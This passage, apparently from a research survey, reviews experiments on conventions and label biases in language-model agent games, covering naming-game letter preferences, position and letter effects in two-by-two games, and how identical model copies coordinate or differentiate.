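Matches then amplify the difference. If two agents each say M with probability 0.563, they match on M with probability 0.563² = 0.317 and on Q with probability 0.437² = 0.191. Agents therefore say M about 1.3 times as often as Q but match on it about 1.7 times as often. They almost always repeat a letter they have just matched on, so M becomes more common in the next round and its share of the matches rises again.

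Mismatches can push in the same direction. Suppose both agents in a mismatched pair have the history of two mismatches in the first row of the table. The one that last said Q says M next with probability 0.848, and the one that last said M repeats it with probability 0.549. Together they say M 1.4 times on average, compared with once if each adopted the other's letter. In the full game, agents remember up to five interactions and their histories differ, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but do not predict how fast a group will converge.

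The bias also appears with labels other than the letters Q and M. Flint Ashery and colleagues selected pairs of random six-character strings for which single agents showed no initial preference, and Llama 3 populations still favoured one string over the other. They found a similar pattern in the base version of Llama 3.1, which had not been trained to follow instructions, so instruction training cannot be the whole cause. The base model chose one random string 50.6 per cent of the time with no memory and 63.0 per cent after one interaction.

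### Why the favoured letter is harder to replace

A committed minority is a group of agents that always give the same answer. Flint Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with matches on one letter, then added committed agents that kept saying the other letter. They looked for the smallest number of committed agents that could switch the rest to their letter.

| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to replace M | Committed agents needed to replace Q |
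|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 | 11 |

To replace M, the committed agents have to cause mismatches and the others have to respond by moving to Q. This is difficult with Llama 3.1 because its agents move to Q less readily than to M. After a match on M followed by a mismatch, an agent moves to Q with probability 0.841, whereas after the mirror-image history it moves to M with probability 0.936. The difference is much larger after two mismatches. An agent that moves to Q is also likely to meet another agent still saying M, which tends to bring it back to M.

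Llama 3.1's threshold is zero because a population in full agreement on Q drifts to M without any committed agents. An agent with two matches on Q in its memory still plays M about 1 per cent of the time, roughly ten times as often as an agent with two matches on M plays Q. These stray choices cause mismatches, and the responses to mismatches favour M. Claude's equal thresholds are consistent with its 26–14 split, which was only weak evidence of a bias. Each threshold comes from ten runs, or three for Llama 3, so small differences between them mean little.

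### Could the models be repeating what they have read?

Language models have probably been trained on much of the large literature on the naming game. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) argued that the agents may therefore recognise the experiment and reproduce its known result. Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the rules resembled. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a choice after a success, and many also predicted that the players would converge. On this view, disguising the letters would not prevent recognition, because the models could still recognise the structure of the game. Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the simulation code narrows an agent's options to the last matching word, which makes further matches on that word likely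 by construction.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that this narrowing is a standard part of the naming game and treats all words alike, so it cannot explain why some win more often. To test recognition, they asked models whether they were facing one player or a population, and the models always answered one player. The strategy the models recommended, sticking with the first letter that succeeded, suits a fixed pair, but in a population it could leave different pairs stuck on different letters. They also point out that a model following a script about stable conventions should not give way to a committed minority, and should be even less likely to abandon Q without one, as Llama 3.1 did.

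Barrie and Törnberg make a good case against calling the convergence spontaneous. A model that has learned about coordination games has a reason to repeat a successful letter, and Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that this would be a natural inference from the prompt. The objection is much weaker against the collective bias, because the fact that players usually converge gives no reason to prefer M to Q, and the favoured option differs between models. Training data may well cause the asymmetry between the letters, but it could do so without the models having memorised the experiment's outcome.

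A later experiment found that a simpler cue, the order in which the names are listed, can also have effects that look like negotiation. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the game on 12 open-weight models, with 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five. Ten of the models formed conventions in most or all runs. At first, every agent saw the names in the same order, and the program replaced any unreadable answer with the first name on the list. Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own order and replaced unreadable answers with a random name. Seven of the eight models tested this way still converged every time, but they took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. The eighth converged in two runs out of three and took at least 14 times as long.

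The common order therefore sped up agreement, but most models could agree without it. Bin Tareaf attributes the remaining speed to the copies' shared preference for certain names. The control changed both the list order and the replacement rule, so it does not separate their effects. Flint Ashery and colleagues shuffled the list from the start, so a common order cannot explain their results.

Details of the prompt can also affect whether a convention forms. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 never formed one under Bin Tareaf's standard prompt but always did when the prompt gave the agents a self-interested persona. With Phi-3, writing the persona as a table instead of a sentence cut the share of runs that reached a convention from 90 per cent to zero.

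### Larger groups and other models

The models in the original experiment date from 2023 and 2024. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to GPT-4o, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, alongside Llama 3.1. To simulate large groups with less computation, the researchers measured each model's probability of choosing each of two words for every possible memory, then drew the agents' choices from those probabilities. They used 11 pairs of words, such as "tall" and "short", which carry meanings and associations that Q and M lack.

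Interaction strengthened some individual preferences, created new ones and reversed a few. Single agents of all four models had nearly the same tendency when choosing between "her" and "his", yet QwQ and Phi-4 populations settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 populations settled on "his". Results were more predictable in larger groups. A few chance early matches can decide the winner in a small group before any systematic preference has much effect, but they tend to cancel out in a large one. For one pair of words, the share of GPT-4o populations that settled on the stronger word rose from 63 per cent to 100 per cent as the groups grew. Some populations needed about 10,000 agents before the winner was certain, while Llama 3.1 populations needed only two for "tall" and "short".

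Chance still matters in groups of the original size. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) studied 24 copies of GPT-4o choosing among three labels with no reward. It found that a label's weak advantage has less influence on the outcome when agents adapt more strongly to what they hear, because they also copy early chance choices more strongly.

In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) saw similar variation with a newer model. They gave 24 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 three meaningless five-letter strings, and different strings won in different runs. This version of the game has no rewards and a memory of 20, and only the listener's memory changes after an interaction, so the result does not contradict the bias found with Llama. When they mixed large, medium and small models from one family and gave each size its own string, the largest or most capable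 model's string won most often in all seven families they tested. Larger models were more likely to repeat the majority string in their memory, which made them harder to convert to another string.

In all these groups, any agent could meet any other. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, instead placed 16 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash in fixed networks where each had only three partners. The agents chose from ten letters and could remember two, five or ten interactions. Longer memories left more letters in use at the end. In decentralised networks, which have short paths between agents, the final matching rate was 99.6 per cent with a memory of two and 85.2 per cent with a memory of ten.

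In networks that were more centralised or tightly clustered, longer memory made the group settle sooner, after 190 interactions instead of 926, but different clusters usually kept different letters. Agents that linked clusters matched less often than the others because they kept meeting agents that used different letters. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert had checked 2,000 choices by agents with no memory and found them close to uniform across the ten letters. The same kind of test missed the preference for M, so this result leaves open whether some letters gained an advantage later.

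Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, used the stored probabilities from the group-size study to simulate up to 100,000 agents. When any agent could meet any other, displacing the favoured word took a larger committed minority than displacing the other word in 34 of 44 combinations of model and word pair, with ties in four others. The original finding about M and Q therefore holds in most of these cases. In the most uneven network, the median share of committed agents needed was 16 per cent when they were scattered at random and about 3 per cent when they held the best-connected places.

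Which label a population favours can depend on who meets whom as well as on the model. With GPT-4o's probabilities, "tall" won at least 99.5 per cent of runs when any agent could meet any other, but "short" won at least 94.5 per cent when each agent had four fixed partners. Tests of a single agent would not reveal this difference.

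## Separating letter, position and meaning in two-by-two games

In the naming game, groups of Llama agents settled on M over Q even though the program shuffled the list for every agent, so the letters themselves must have mattered, not their position. But in most games that researchers give to language models, the prompt calls the actions A and B, lists A first, and sometimes uses words such as "Cooperate" that describe what an action does. If a model chooses A too often in such a game, the cause could be the letter, its position in the list or the label's meaning.

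Researchers can separate the effects of letter, position and meaning by changing the prompt. Exchanging A and B between the two actions, with A still listed first, shows whether the label affects the choice at all. Listing B before A shows whether the choice follows the letter or the position. Replacing a meaningful word with a neutral one tests the effect of the original word's meaning, although the neutral word may introduce its own bias.

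### Letter bias in exam questions

These tests began with multiple-choice exams. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), Zheng, Zhou and colleagues studied 20 models and traced their unstable answers mainly to a prior preference for certain option letters. On one benchmark, LLaMA-30B answered 53.1 per cent of questions correctly with the answers in their usual places, 68.2 per cent when every correct answer was at A, and 41.2 per cent when every correct answer was at D.

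To find the cause, Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same questions with the letters in a random order, such as B, D, A, C, and then with no letters, so that the model had to write out its answer. They measured how often the model was right when the correct answer was at each letter, and took the standard deviation of the four rates, which would be close to zero for a model with no bias. For GPT-3.5 it was 5.5 percentage points in the usual format and 5.1 with shuffled letters, so breaking the link between letter and position made little difference. Without letters, the standard deviation fell to 1.0.

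Position still mattered for some models. LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B remained clearly uneven without the letters. Two sizes of Llama 2 became slightly more uneven on two of the three benchmarks, which suggests that letter and position had biased them in opposite directions.

Models of different sizes trained on the same data also favoured different letters. Letter frequency in the training data therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that model size and training settings matter too. Telling GPT-3.5 that the options were in random order and that it should consider them without bias did not help.

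Their correction method, PriDe, treats an answer as the product of two influences:

P(d) ∝ L(d) × C(o),

where d is a letter, o is the option it names, L(d) is the pull of the letter, and C(o) is the probability that the model would give the option without that pull. The method rotates the options through the letters, so that each letter names each option once. If we average the logarithm of each letter's probability over these rotations, the options contribute the same amount to every letter, and any remaining difference comes from L. PriDe estimates L on a small share of the questions, such as 5 per cent, and divides it out of the answers to the rest.

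As an invented example with two options, suppose that a model outputs A with probability 0.95 when A names the better option and 0.45 when it names the worse one. The odds in favour of A are 19 to 1 in the first case and 9 to 11 in the second. Multiplying them cancels the effect of the options, and the square root gives the odds due to the letter alone:

√(19 × 9/11) ≈ 3.9.

If the options were equally good, this model would choose A about 80 per cent of the time. After the correction, it would give the better option a probability of 0.83 whichever letter labels it, and would choose evenly between equally good options.

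In an ordinary list, A always comes first, so L also includes any position bias. The correction removes both biases together, which is enough for marking an exam, but explaining a choice in a game requires knowing how much each bias contributed, and the correction doesn't show that.

### Exchanging A and B in the stag hunt

Herr, Acero and colleagues applied the exchange to a stag hunt in *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (2024). If both players hunt the stag, they get 5 points each, and if both hunt the hare, they get 2 each. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 4 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Both matching pairs of choices are equilibria, so the payoffs give a reason for either choice.

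When A meant hare and B meant stag, GPT-4o chose stag in every game when it had to answer at once and in 95 per cent of games when it reasoned first. After the researchers swapped the letters, it chose hare in 75.3 per cent of games when answering at once and in every game when it reasoned first. Anyone who ran only one version would have concluded that the model was either very trusting or very cautious. People in an earlier experiment chose stag 62 per cent of the time under time pressure and 52.5 per cent without it, but they saw only one assignment of the letters, so it is unknown whether swapping them would have changed their choices.

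The models adapted their reasoning to the letters. In one example, GPT-4-Turbo recommended B when B was the hare because it guaranteed at least 2 points. When B was the stag, the model again called B the safer option, while noting that B might earn nothing.

This kind of exchange cannot show whether GPT-4o favoured the letter B or the second place in the list. Herr and colleagues therefore balanced the letters across the two actions in a larger experiment and also varied the order. The table shows their results for the stag hunt when models answered immediately. The last two columns average over the two orders, and both would be 50 for a model with no bias.

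| Model | Chose A when A came first (%) | Chose A when B came first (%) | Average for the letter A (%) | Average for the first place (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67 | 0 | 34 | 84 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 26 | 46 | 36 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 74 | 49 | 26 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100 | 50 | 75 | 75 |

GPT-4o had almost no overall preference between the letters but strongly favoured the action listed second. GPT-3.5 favoured the action listed first and, less strongly, the letter B, while Llama-3-8B favoured the letter A and the first-listed action to the same degree. When GPT-3.5 reasoned before answering, it chose the first-listed action about 58 per cent of the time on average, down from 84 per cent. Reasoning helped GPT-4o less, and the model still chose the second-listed action about 65 per cent of the time.

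GPT-3.5's bias came mainly from the letters in the exam questions but mainly from position in this game. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, and their prompts certainly differed, but the contrast is a good reason to check whether a correction that works on exams also works in games.

### When the extra probability followed A

Both teams measured what a model chose. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) also measured what the model had inferred about its opponent before choosing. They tested three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, in repeated two-by-two games. The payoffs were random numbers between 0 and 10, and the opponent chose A with a fixed probability that the model had to infer from up to 30 earlier rounds. The model then answered with a single letter.

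To estimate the model's belief about the opponent, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts the opponent's strategy from the model's internal activations just before it answers. The probe's prediction implies a best response, the action a with the highest expected payoff

Σ_b p(b) u(a, b),

where p(b) is the probability that the opponent chooses b, and u(a, b) is the model's payoff. Unlike a tied coordination game, almost every game of this kind has one action that is better than the other.

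Over 1,000 games, the model often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when its letter was A. When its letter was B, the probability was much lower and varied widely, even if the belief clearly favoured B. When Sobotka and colleagues listed B before A, the extra probability stayed with A, which showed that the bias was towards the letter and not the position. They describe letter biases as a general weakness of the models, but Llama 3.1 70B is the only open-weight model they name as leaning towards A.

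The labels hardly affected the models' beliefs about their opponents. The researchers repeated the belief tests with the labels in the order A and B, in the order B and A, and with Z and Y instead. The probes recovered the opponent's strategy about equally well each time, and the models' stated estimates were similarly stable. The letter must therefore affect how the model turns its beliefs into an action. The test of letter bias used only A and B, so it doesn't show whether Z or Y would also attract extra probability.

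The gap between belief and action greatly reduced Llama 3.1 70B's payoff. The model achieved only 34.4 per cent of the possible improvement over random choice. Best responses to the belief decoded from its activations would have achieved 96.2 per cent of the remaining improvement. Letter bias accounts for part of this loss, but the experiment does not measure how much.

Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced the bias. The model divided its probability more evenly between the letters and chose B more often when B was the best response. Sobotka and colleagues call the improvement partial when A came first and large when B came first. But stating beliefs did not consistently raise payoffs across the games they studied, so reducing letter bias does not necessarily improve play.

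### Newer models and written reasoning

The same team also tested three commercial models released between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without reasoning, still had a bias, but towards B. Because B was also the second action, the model may have preferred either the letter or the position. The bias did little harm in the two-action games, where always taking the best response to its own stated belief would have raised the model's expected payoff in only 8.5 per cent of games. This figure rose to 28.1 per cent when the researchers added a third action, though larger games also give a model more ways to go wrong that are unrelated to labels.

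GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before answering, showed little of the bias. Claude's reasoning included estimates of the opponent's strategy, which served the same role as the belief the researchers had added to the prompt. This is consistent with written beliefs weakening the letter's influence, but the researchers did not test whether Claude would show more bias if prevented from writing its estimates.

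Reasoning could find a better action in these games, but it can't when the actions are tied, and GPT-oss-120B often defaulted to the first item in the matching questions. A model could pass the test with random payoffs and still rely heavily on labels in the button game. Experimenters can even use this reliance deliberately, by choosing letters that set an agent's starting behaviour before training.

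### From Cooperate and Defect to Circle and Square

Unlike a letter such as A, a word such as "Cooperate" gives a player information about the action it labels. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) tested the effect of such words in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

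In the standard version, copies of each model played each other for 50 rounds, giving one-word answers. Three larger models cooperated in every round of every run. To find out what kept them cooperating, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos changed the standard prompt in four steps. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which the first player cooperated.

| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
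|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the game and states its equilibrium | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Names the game without stating the equilibrium | 3 | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| Describes a neutral "decision task" | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Also doubles each payoff and adds 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Also replaces Cooperate and Defect with Circle and Square | 72 | 52 | 36 | 47 |

Removing the name "prisoner's dilemma" from the prompt and changing the size of the payoffs made little difference to the larger models, but replacing the two action labels disrupted their near-total cooperation. The smallest model almost always defected when the prompt named the game and cooperated far more when it didn't, so its apparently rational play seems to have depended on recognising the game.

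The Circle and Square results come from three to five runs per model and vary a good deal between runs. At temperature zero, Qwen2.5-72B still chose the cooperative action in every round under the new labels. A bias towards one shape or towards the first action listed could produce this result, and testing one disguised game cannot rule that out. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos therefore also generated 48 games with random payoffs and assigned Circle and Square to the actions at random. In the six games that were social dilemmas like the prisoner's dilemma, the three larger models cooperated between 0 and 39 per cent of the time.

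Switching to neutral labels did not reveal an ability to find equilibria that meaningful labels had been masking. Across the 48 games, Qwen2.5-72B came close to an equilibrium in 42 per cent of cases, and Llama-3-70B in none. The meaningful labels had kept the models to one pattern of play, but without them the models still did not reliably follow the payoffs.

The researchers also examined Llama-3-8B with a logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into token probabilities as if the network ended there. With the original words, the probability of "Cooperate" rose to about 0.95 near the end of the network, and the last layers then cut it to below 0.4. The late rise disappeared with Circle and Square. It also appeared in a version of the model without instruction training, so instruction training did not create it. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos suggest the model learned it from the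 largely cooperative tone of human writing, but they did not test this.

Replacing the meaningful words with neutral labels removed the influence of meaning, but the order of the labels still had an effect inside the model. For six of the random games, the logit lens curves fell into two shapes, depending on whether the prompt listed Circle or Square first rather than on the game's structure.

List order also makes it harder to interpret the results of another of the team's games, in which the players want to meet but one prefers the opera and the other football. When different models played each other and answered at once, 11 of the 12 pairings settled mostly or entirely on the opera, the first player's favourite. The opera was also listed first, so the models may have deferred to the first player or taken the first option.

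### Why a meaningful word differs from a letter

Exchanging two letters leaves a prompt equally informative, but exchanging "Cooperate" and "Defect" would make it misleading, because "Cooperate" would name the action that exploits the other player. A model that still chose "Cooperate" might favor the word whichever action it labels, or it might rely on the word as a description of the action. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos replaced the words but did not exchange them, so their experiment shows that the words sustained cooperation but does not distinguish between these two explanations.

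A meaningful word can also be a sensible guide to a partner's behaviour. A player who reads "Cooperate" can expect the other player to understand it the same way. The word is still a label by the definition used here, because the payoffs are the same without it. But a model that responds to the word may be using real evidence about how its partner will understand the game, while a bias towards the letter A provides no such evidence unless the partner shares the bias.

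### Kings, peasants and Agent D

Loaded words do not always change what models do. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four copies of a model drew money from a shared pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each round, three "peasants" took up to $30 each. A "king" then saw what they had taken and could take any amount of the rest. The remaining money doubled, up to $120, before the next round, and the game ended if less than $12 was left.

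Many of the models collapsed the pool quickly when they played with a king. To test whether they were imitating the greedy kings of literature, Borah replaced "king" with "Agent D" and "peasant" with "Agent A" and kept every rule the same. GPT-4o-mini still collapsed the pool within about a round in all five runs. Its most powerful agent took on average 96.1 per cent of the remaining money as a king and 98.3 per cent as Agent D. GPT-4o kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in every run, and its most powerful agent took on average 29.7 per cent as a king and 30.0 per cent as Agent D.

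This is fair evidence against the literary explanation for these two models, since they behaved so differently and neither changed. With five runs each, it cannot exclude a small effect, and GPT-4o-mini could hardly have collapsed the pool any sooner. The names also identified players rather than actions. The actions were amounts of money, which an experimenter cannot rename freely without hiding the payoffs. Sobotka and colleagues found similar stability in a poker game when they named the cards with letters instead of numbers and made the bets larger. The models inferred an opponent's card about as well as before, but the test did not measure how they bet.

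The king also had a clear reason to act as it did, because moving last with no limit on what it could take was very valuable under any title. Labels have the most influence when actions have equal payoffs. Games like the stag hunt, where the payoffs can justify either choice, also seem vulnerable, especially when the model must answer immediately. But the prisoner's dilemma shows that a label describing the choice itself can sway a model even when the other action has a strictly higher payoff, at least for the older models that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested.

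## Copies of one model that must choose different actions

A shared preference for one label helps two copies of a model match, but it hurts them when they must choose different actions, for example when each should take a different job from the same list. They would do better without the preference, but two identical agents choosing between two actions would still fail at least half the time.

### The limit for identical agents

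If each copy independently outputs A with probability p, their chance of differing, 2p(1 − p), can be rewritten as

1/2 − 2(p − 1/2)².

A square can't be negative, so this probability is at most one half, and it equals one half only when p is one half. With K actions, two copies differ with probability at most 1 − 1/K, which they reach when they choose each action with equal probability. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove this bound in *Theory of Scene* and note that it holds for every model, shared prompt and temperature.

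Better reasoning doesn't raise the limit, because the copies share the reasoning too. A copy that expects its partner to take A will choose B, but the partner expects the same and also chooses B. A coin toss that both can see doesn't help either, since both respond to heads in the same way. The copies' probabilities have to differ. If one outputs A with probability p₁ and the other with probability p₂, they choose different letters with probability

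p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁),

which is 1 when one always outputs A and the other always outputs B. A player number is enough to achieve this, provided both copies follow a rule such as "player 1 takes A and player 2 takes B". The number names a player instead of an action, but it works much like a label, because it changes no payoff and still settles who does what.

The limit applies to a single round. Copies that toss coins in every round will soon choose different actions by chance, and each can then repeat its last choice.

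### Thirteen models facing copies of themselves

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared games that reward players for choosing the same action with games that reward them for choosing different ones. They told each of 13 models to maximise its own reward and that its counterpart was running the same model. The copies played once, without communication or memory, in seven scored types of two-player game with two to ten actions. Including three control games and a set of team games, the study covers about 53,000 plays.

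Each copy returned a probability for every action, and the researchers calculated the expected joint payoff from the two answers. They turned this payoff, a, into a score:

s = (a − N) / (O − N) if a ≥ N,

s = (a − N) / (N − W) if a < N.

O is the best joint payoff in the table and W is the worst. N is the lowest joint payoff in any symmetric equilibrium, meaning one in which both players use the same strategy. The score is therefore 0 when the joint payoff equals N, +1 when it equals O and −1 when it equals W.

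Suppose a game pays each of two copies one point if they press different buttons. The best joint payoff is 2, the worst is 0, and the expected joint payoff is 1 if both copies choose by flipping a fair coin. The score here is the expected joint payoff minus 1. If each copy presses A with probability 0.9, the expected joint payoff is 0.36 and the score is −0.64. If each presses A with probability p, the score is −(2p − 1)², so it falls below −0.5 only when both copies put more than 85 per cent on the same button. Either copy can guarantee a score of 0 by choosing 50–50, whatever its partner does.

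The table shows the results for the 11 open-weight models. In the public goods game, contributing benefits both players but costs the contributor. In the battle of the sexes, the players want to choose the same action but disagree about which one they prefer.

| Game | Scores of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Stag hunt and public goods | 0.7 to 0.9 for Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Mostly 0.2 to 0.65 |
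| Chicken | −0.21 to 0.76, with most near 0 |
| Battle of the sexes | Mixed, with some sharply negative and Gemma 4 e4B at −0.88 |
| Anti-coordination | Below −0.5 for several, including Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B |

In the coordination game, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored close to the two commercial models. Gemma 3 12B was among the better open-weight models when copies had to choose the same action, but among the worst when they had to choose different ones. Neither model size nor the number of actions predicted the scores well.

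The commercial models did much better. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four, including anti-coordination, and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma, public goods and the battle of the sexes.

A positive score in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt or a public goods game is weak evidence about labels, because players can already identify the action that is best for both from the payoffs. Anti-coordination games, where players must choose different actions, are more informative because identical copies can't reliably reach the best outcome by reasoning alone.

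### What could have told the copies apart

GPT-5.6 Luna's score in anti-coordination is higher than identical copies should be able to achieve. Suppose each copy puts all its probability on one of k actions, chosen evenly at random. A play scores +1 when the copies differ and −1 when they match, so the average is

(1 − 1/k) − 1/k = 1 − 2/k.

Two copies that choose uniformly at random have an expected score of 0 with two actions and 0.8 with ten, or about 0.57 on average across two to ten actions. If all pairs of different actions give the same score, copies with identical prompts cannot average more than this. Luck can therefore explain much of a high score in games with many actions, but it cannot explain a score of 0.86 or more across all sizes, so something probably distinguished the copies.

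One possibility is the rotation of the labels. Sinishaw and colleagues rotated the labels between plays, and they write that this prevents a model that favours the first option from appearing to coordinate. That is true only if the two copies received different rotations, and they do not specify whether this was so. If both copies received the same rotation, a program that always takes the first option would score +1 in a tied coordination game and −1 in anti-coordination. It would also pass the study's check for label bias, which measures how much a score changes between rotations, because its score would be the same in every rotation.

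The low scores suggest that the copies shared a rotation. If their options had been relabelled independently, two copies that always took the first option would have matched only one time in k, so they could not have come close to the worst outcome, as several open-weight models did. Unequal payoffs could also have drawn both copies to one action, but a shared rotation is the simpler explanation. The commercial models' success is also unlikely to come from a fixed difference between the copies' rotations, because that would have separated the weaker models' copies too.

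Player numbers are a more likely source. In describing their method, the researchers say the two copies answer "as Players 1 and 2", but in discussing the results, they attribute the failures to the lack of any player index. The paper does not include the prompts, and the researchers plan to release their code once a publisher accepts the paper.

A score of −0.88 in the battle of the sexes means that the two copies of Gemma 4 e4B almost never matched. Copies with identical prompts would have matched at least half the time with two actions and at least a fifth of the time with five, the most this game used. So the prompts must have shown each copy which payoffs were its own, and each copy probably chose the action that could give it the highest payoff. If the prompts did this by naming one copy player 1 and the other player 2, the same wording would have given the copies a way to choose different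 actions in anti-coordination.

The prompt may instead have shown each copy the table from its own side. A fully symmetric anti-coordination game would then look the same to both copies. But the researchers chose uneven payoff values to avoid accidental ties, so one pair of different actions may have had higher payoffs than the others. Each copy could then have chosen its own action from that pair.

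The open-weight models failed at the same games, so the commercial models' results are good evidence that the commercial models can use a difference between players. These results don't show that copies can choose different actions when nothing distinguishes them.

### Teams of copies

In the team games, two teams of two or three copies played each other, and payoffs depended only on how many agents chose each action. Sinishaw and colleagues left out the commercial models because of the cost. With two actions, all 11 open-weight models scored above 0 in a threshold game, which gives a payoff only if each team reaches its own target number. DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B also did well in several other games. But eight models scored below 0 in team coordination, in congestion (where crowding an action lowers its payoff) and in a game where one agent can give up some of its payoff to benefit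 everyone.

With three actions, coordination mostly failed. DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B still scored clearly above 0 only in the threshold game, at 0.21 and 0.24, and the other models scored below 0 in nearly every game. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that an extra action greatly increases the number of ways a team can divide, which makes teammates harder to predict. That may be right, but the experiment does not test it. The results also do not show how the two strongest models would have done with three actions.

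### Player numbers and reversed lists

Yuan and colleagues tested directly whether a number can make copies choose different actions. Two copies of Qwen3.5-35B had ten steps to collect eight objects. In one version, they could collect an object only if exactly one of them chose it; in the other, only if both chose it at once. The researchers prompted each copy to work out whether to divide the objects or converge on them, then take the part its role implied. The table gives the percentage of episodes completed at temperature 0.

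| What distinguished the copies | When they had to differ | When they had to match |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7 | 100 |
| The names "A0" and "A1" | 92.7 | 100 |
| The names "Leader" and "Follower" | 100 | 100 |

Raising the temperature was much less effective than giving each copy a name. Copies with nothing to distinguish them completed at most 12.7 per cent of the episodes in which they had to choose different actions.

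To choose different actions, copies with different names also need a rule for using those names. Without the special prompt, copies called Leader and Follower completed no episodes at temperature 0 when they had to divide a set of coloured balls. They kept choosing the same ball, colliding and revising their choices in the same way.

Yuan and colleagues also reversed the list of objects for one copy. With an ordinary reasoning prompt, this raised success from 40.7 to 94.7 per cent when the copies had to differ, and cut it from 96.7 per cent to zero when they had to match. Both copies tended to start at the top of their list, so the reversal made them start from opposite ends. With the special prompt, the copies still succeeded in 93.3 per cent of the matching episodes, often by sorting the objects by name, which gave both copies the same order.

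Some models propose player numbers as tie-breakers without being told to. In *LoopBench*, Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues (2025) arranged copies of a model in a ring and asked each to choose whichever of two colours its neighbours weren't using. If all the copies start with the same colour and all switch, they clash again. Copies of GPT-4.1 Nano mostly stayed in this loop, while copies of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 often escaped because some of them waited. In a small additional test, a copy of GPT-5.1 proposed that the agent with the smallest ID should switch while the others stayed. The prompt had given each agent its own ID and its neighbours' IDs.

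### Copies without numbers

Unnumbered copies can still end up choosing different actions over several rounds if they choose randomly, but models often fail to choose randomly. Wang (2026), in *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, asked four models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, to pick at random between two equally good options. The models gave fixed answers or answers that depended on the label.

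Wang then put 12 copies of a model on a three-lane track, half moving in each direction. Two copies that met head-on could block each other by aiming for the same space. When a blocked copy of GPT-6.2 Astra faced the same situation again, it repeated its answer about 19 times in 20. Wang offered the copies a die, a tool that picks an option at random using weights the model chooses. When the two copies saw different surroundings, the die raised the share of encounters that GPT-6.2 Astra resolved in one round from about a fifth to about half. Claude Opus 5.5 varied its answers more and resolved about half in one round without the die.

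In another task, 81 copies each had to choose a role different from those of their neighbours. Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model whose copies removed every clash. When Wang asked for its reasons in a separate test, it explained that a neighbour in the same position would make the same choice, so chance should decide which of them moves. This correctly describes the problem facing identical agents, but neighbours in the full task never moved at the same time. In that task, the die mainly helped copies leave arrangements that no single move could improve.

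### Guessing a number as a group

In the group number-guessing game, each player submits a number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The players see only whether their total was too high or too low, and sometimes by how much. Copies that react identically can easily overshoot. If the total for ten players is 20 too low and each adds 20, the total rises by 200. If the total is 3 too low and the players can use only whole numbers, they can't reach the target by all making the same change, so some players must change their numbers while others keep theirs.

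*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares model groups of 2 to 17 players with human groups of the same sizes. The "action bias" in the title is a tendency to change one's number in almost every round, and does not refer to action labels or the size of moves. In the largest groups, 19 per cent of people kept the same number throughout a game when they knew the size of the error, while no copy of any model did so. Keeping the same number left the other players with fewer changes to adjust to.

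Maini and colleagues measured the size of moves separately and found that human groups corrected about 77 per cent of their error on average, while model groups corrected about 139 per cent and so tended to overshoot. Copies of one model often made very similar or identical guesses, but mixing different models did not improve performance.

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) gave ten copies of GPT-4.1 different personas in the same game. The personas produced lasting differences in how the copies played but did not significantly change the share of groups that succeeded. A persona doesn't specify which copy should move and which should stay, as a rule for players 1 and 2 would.

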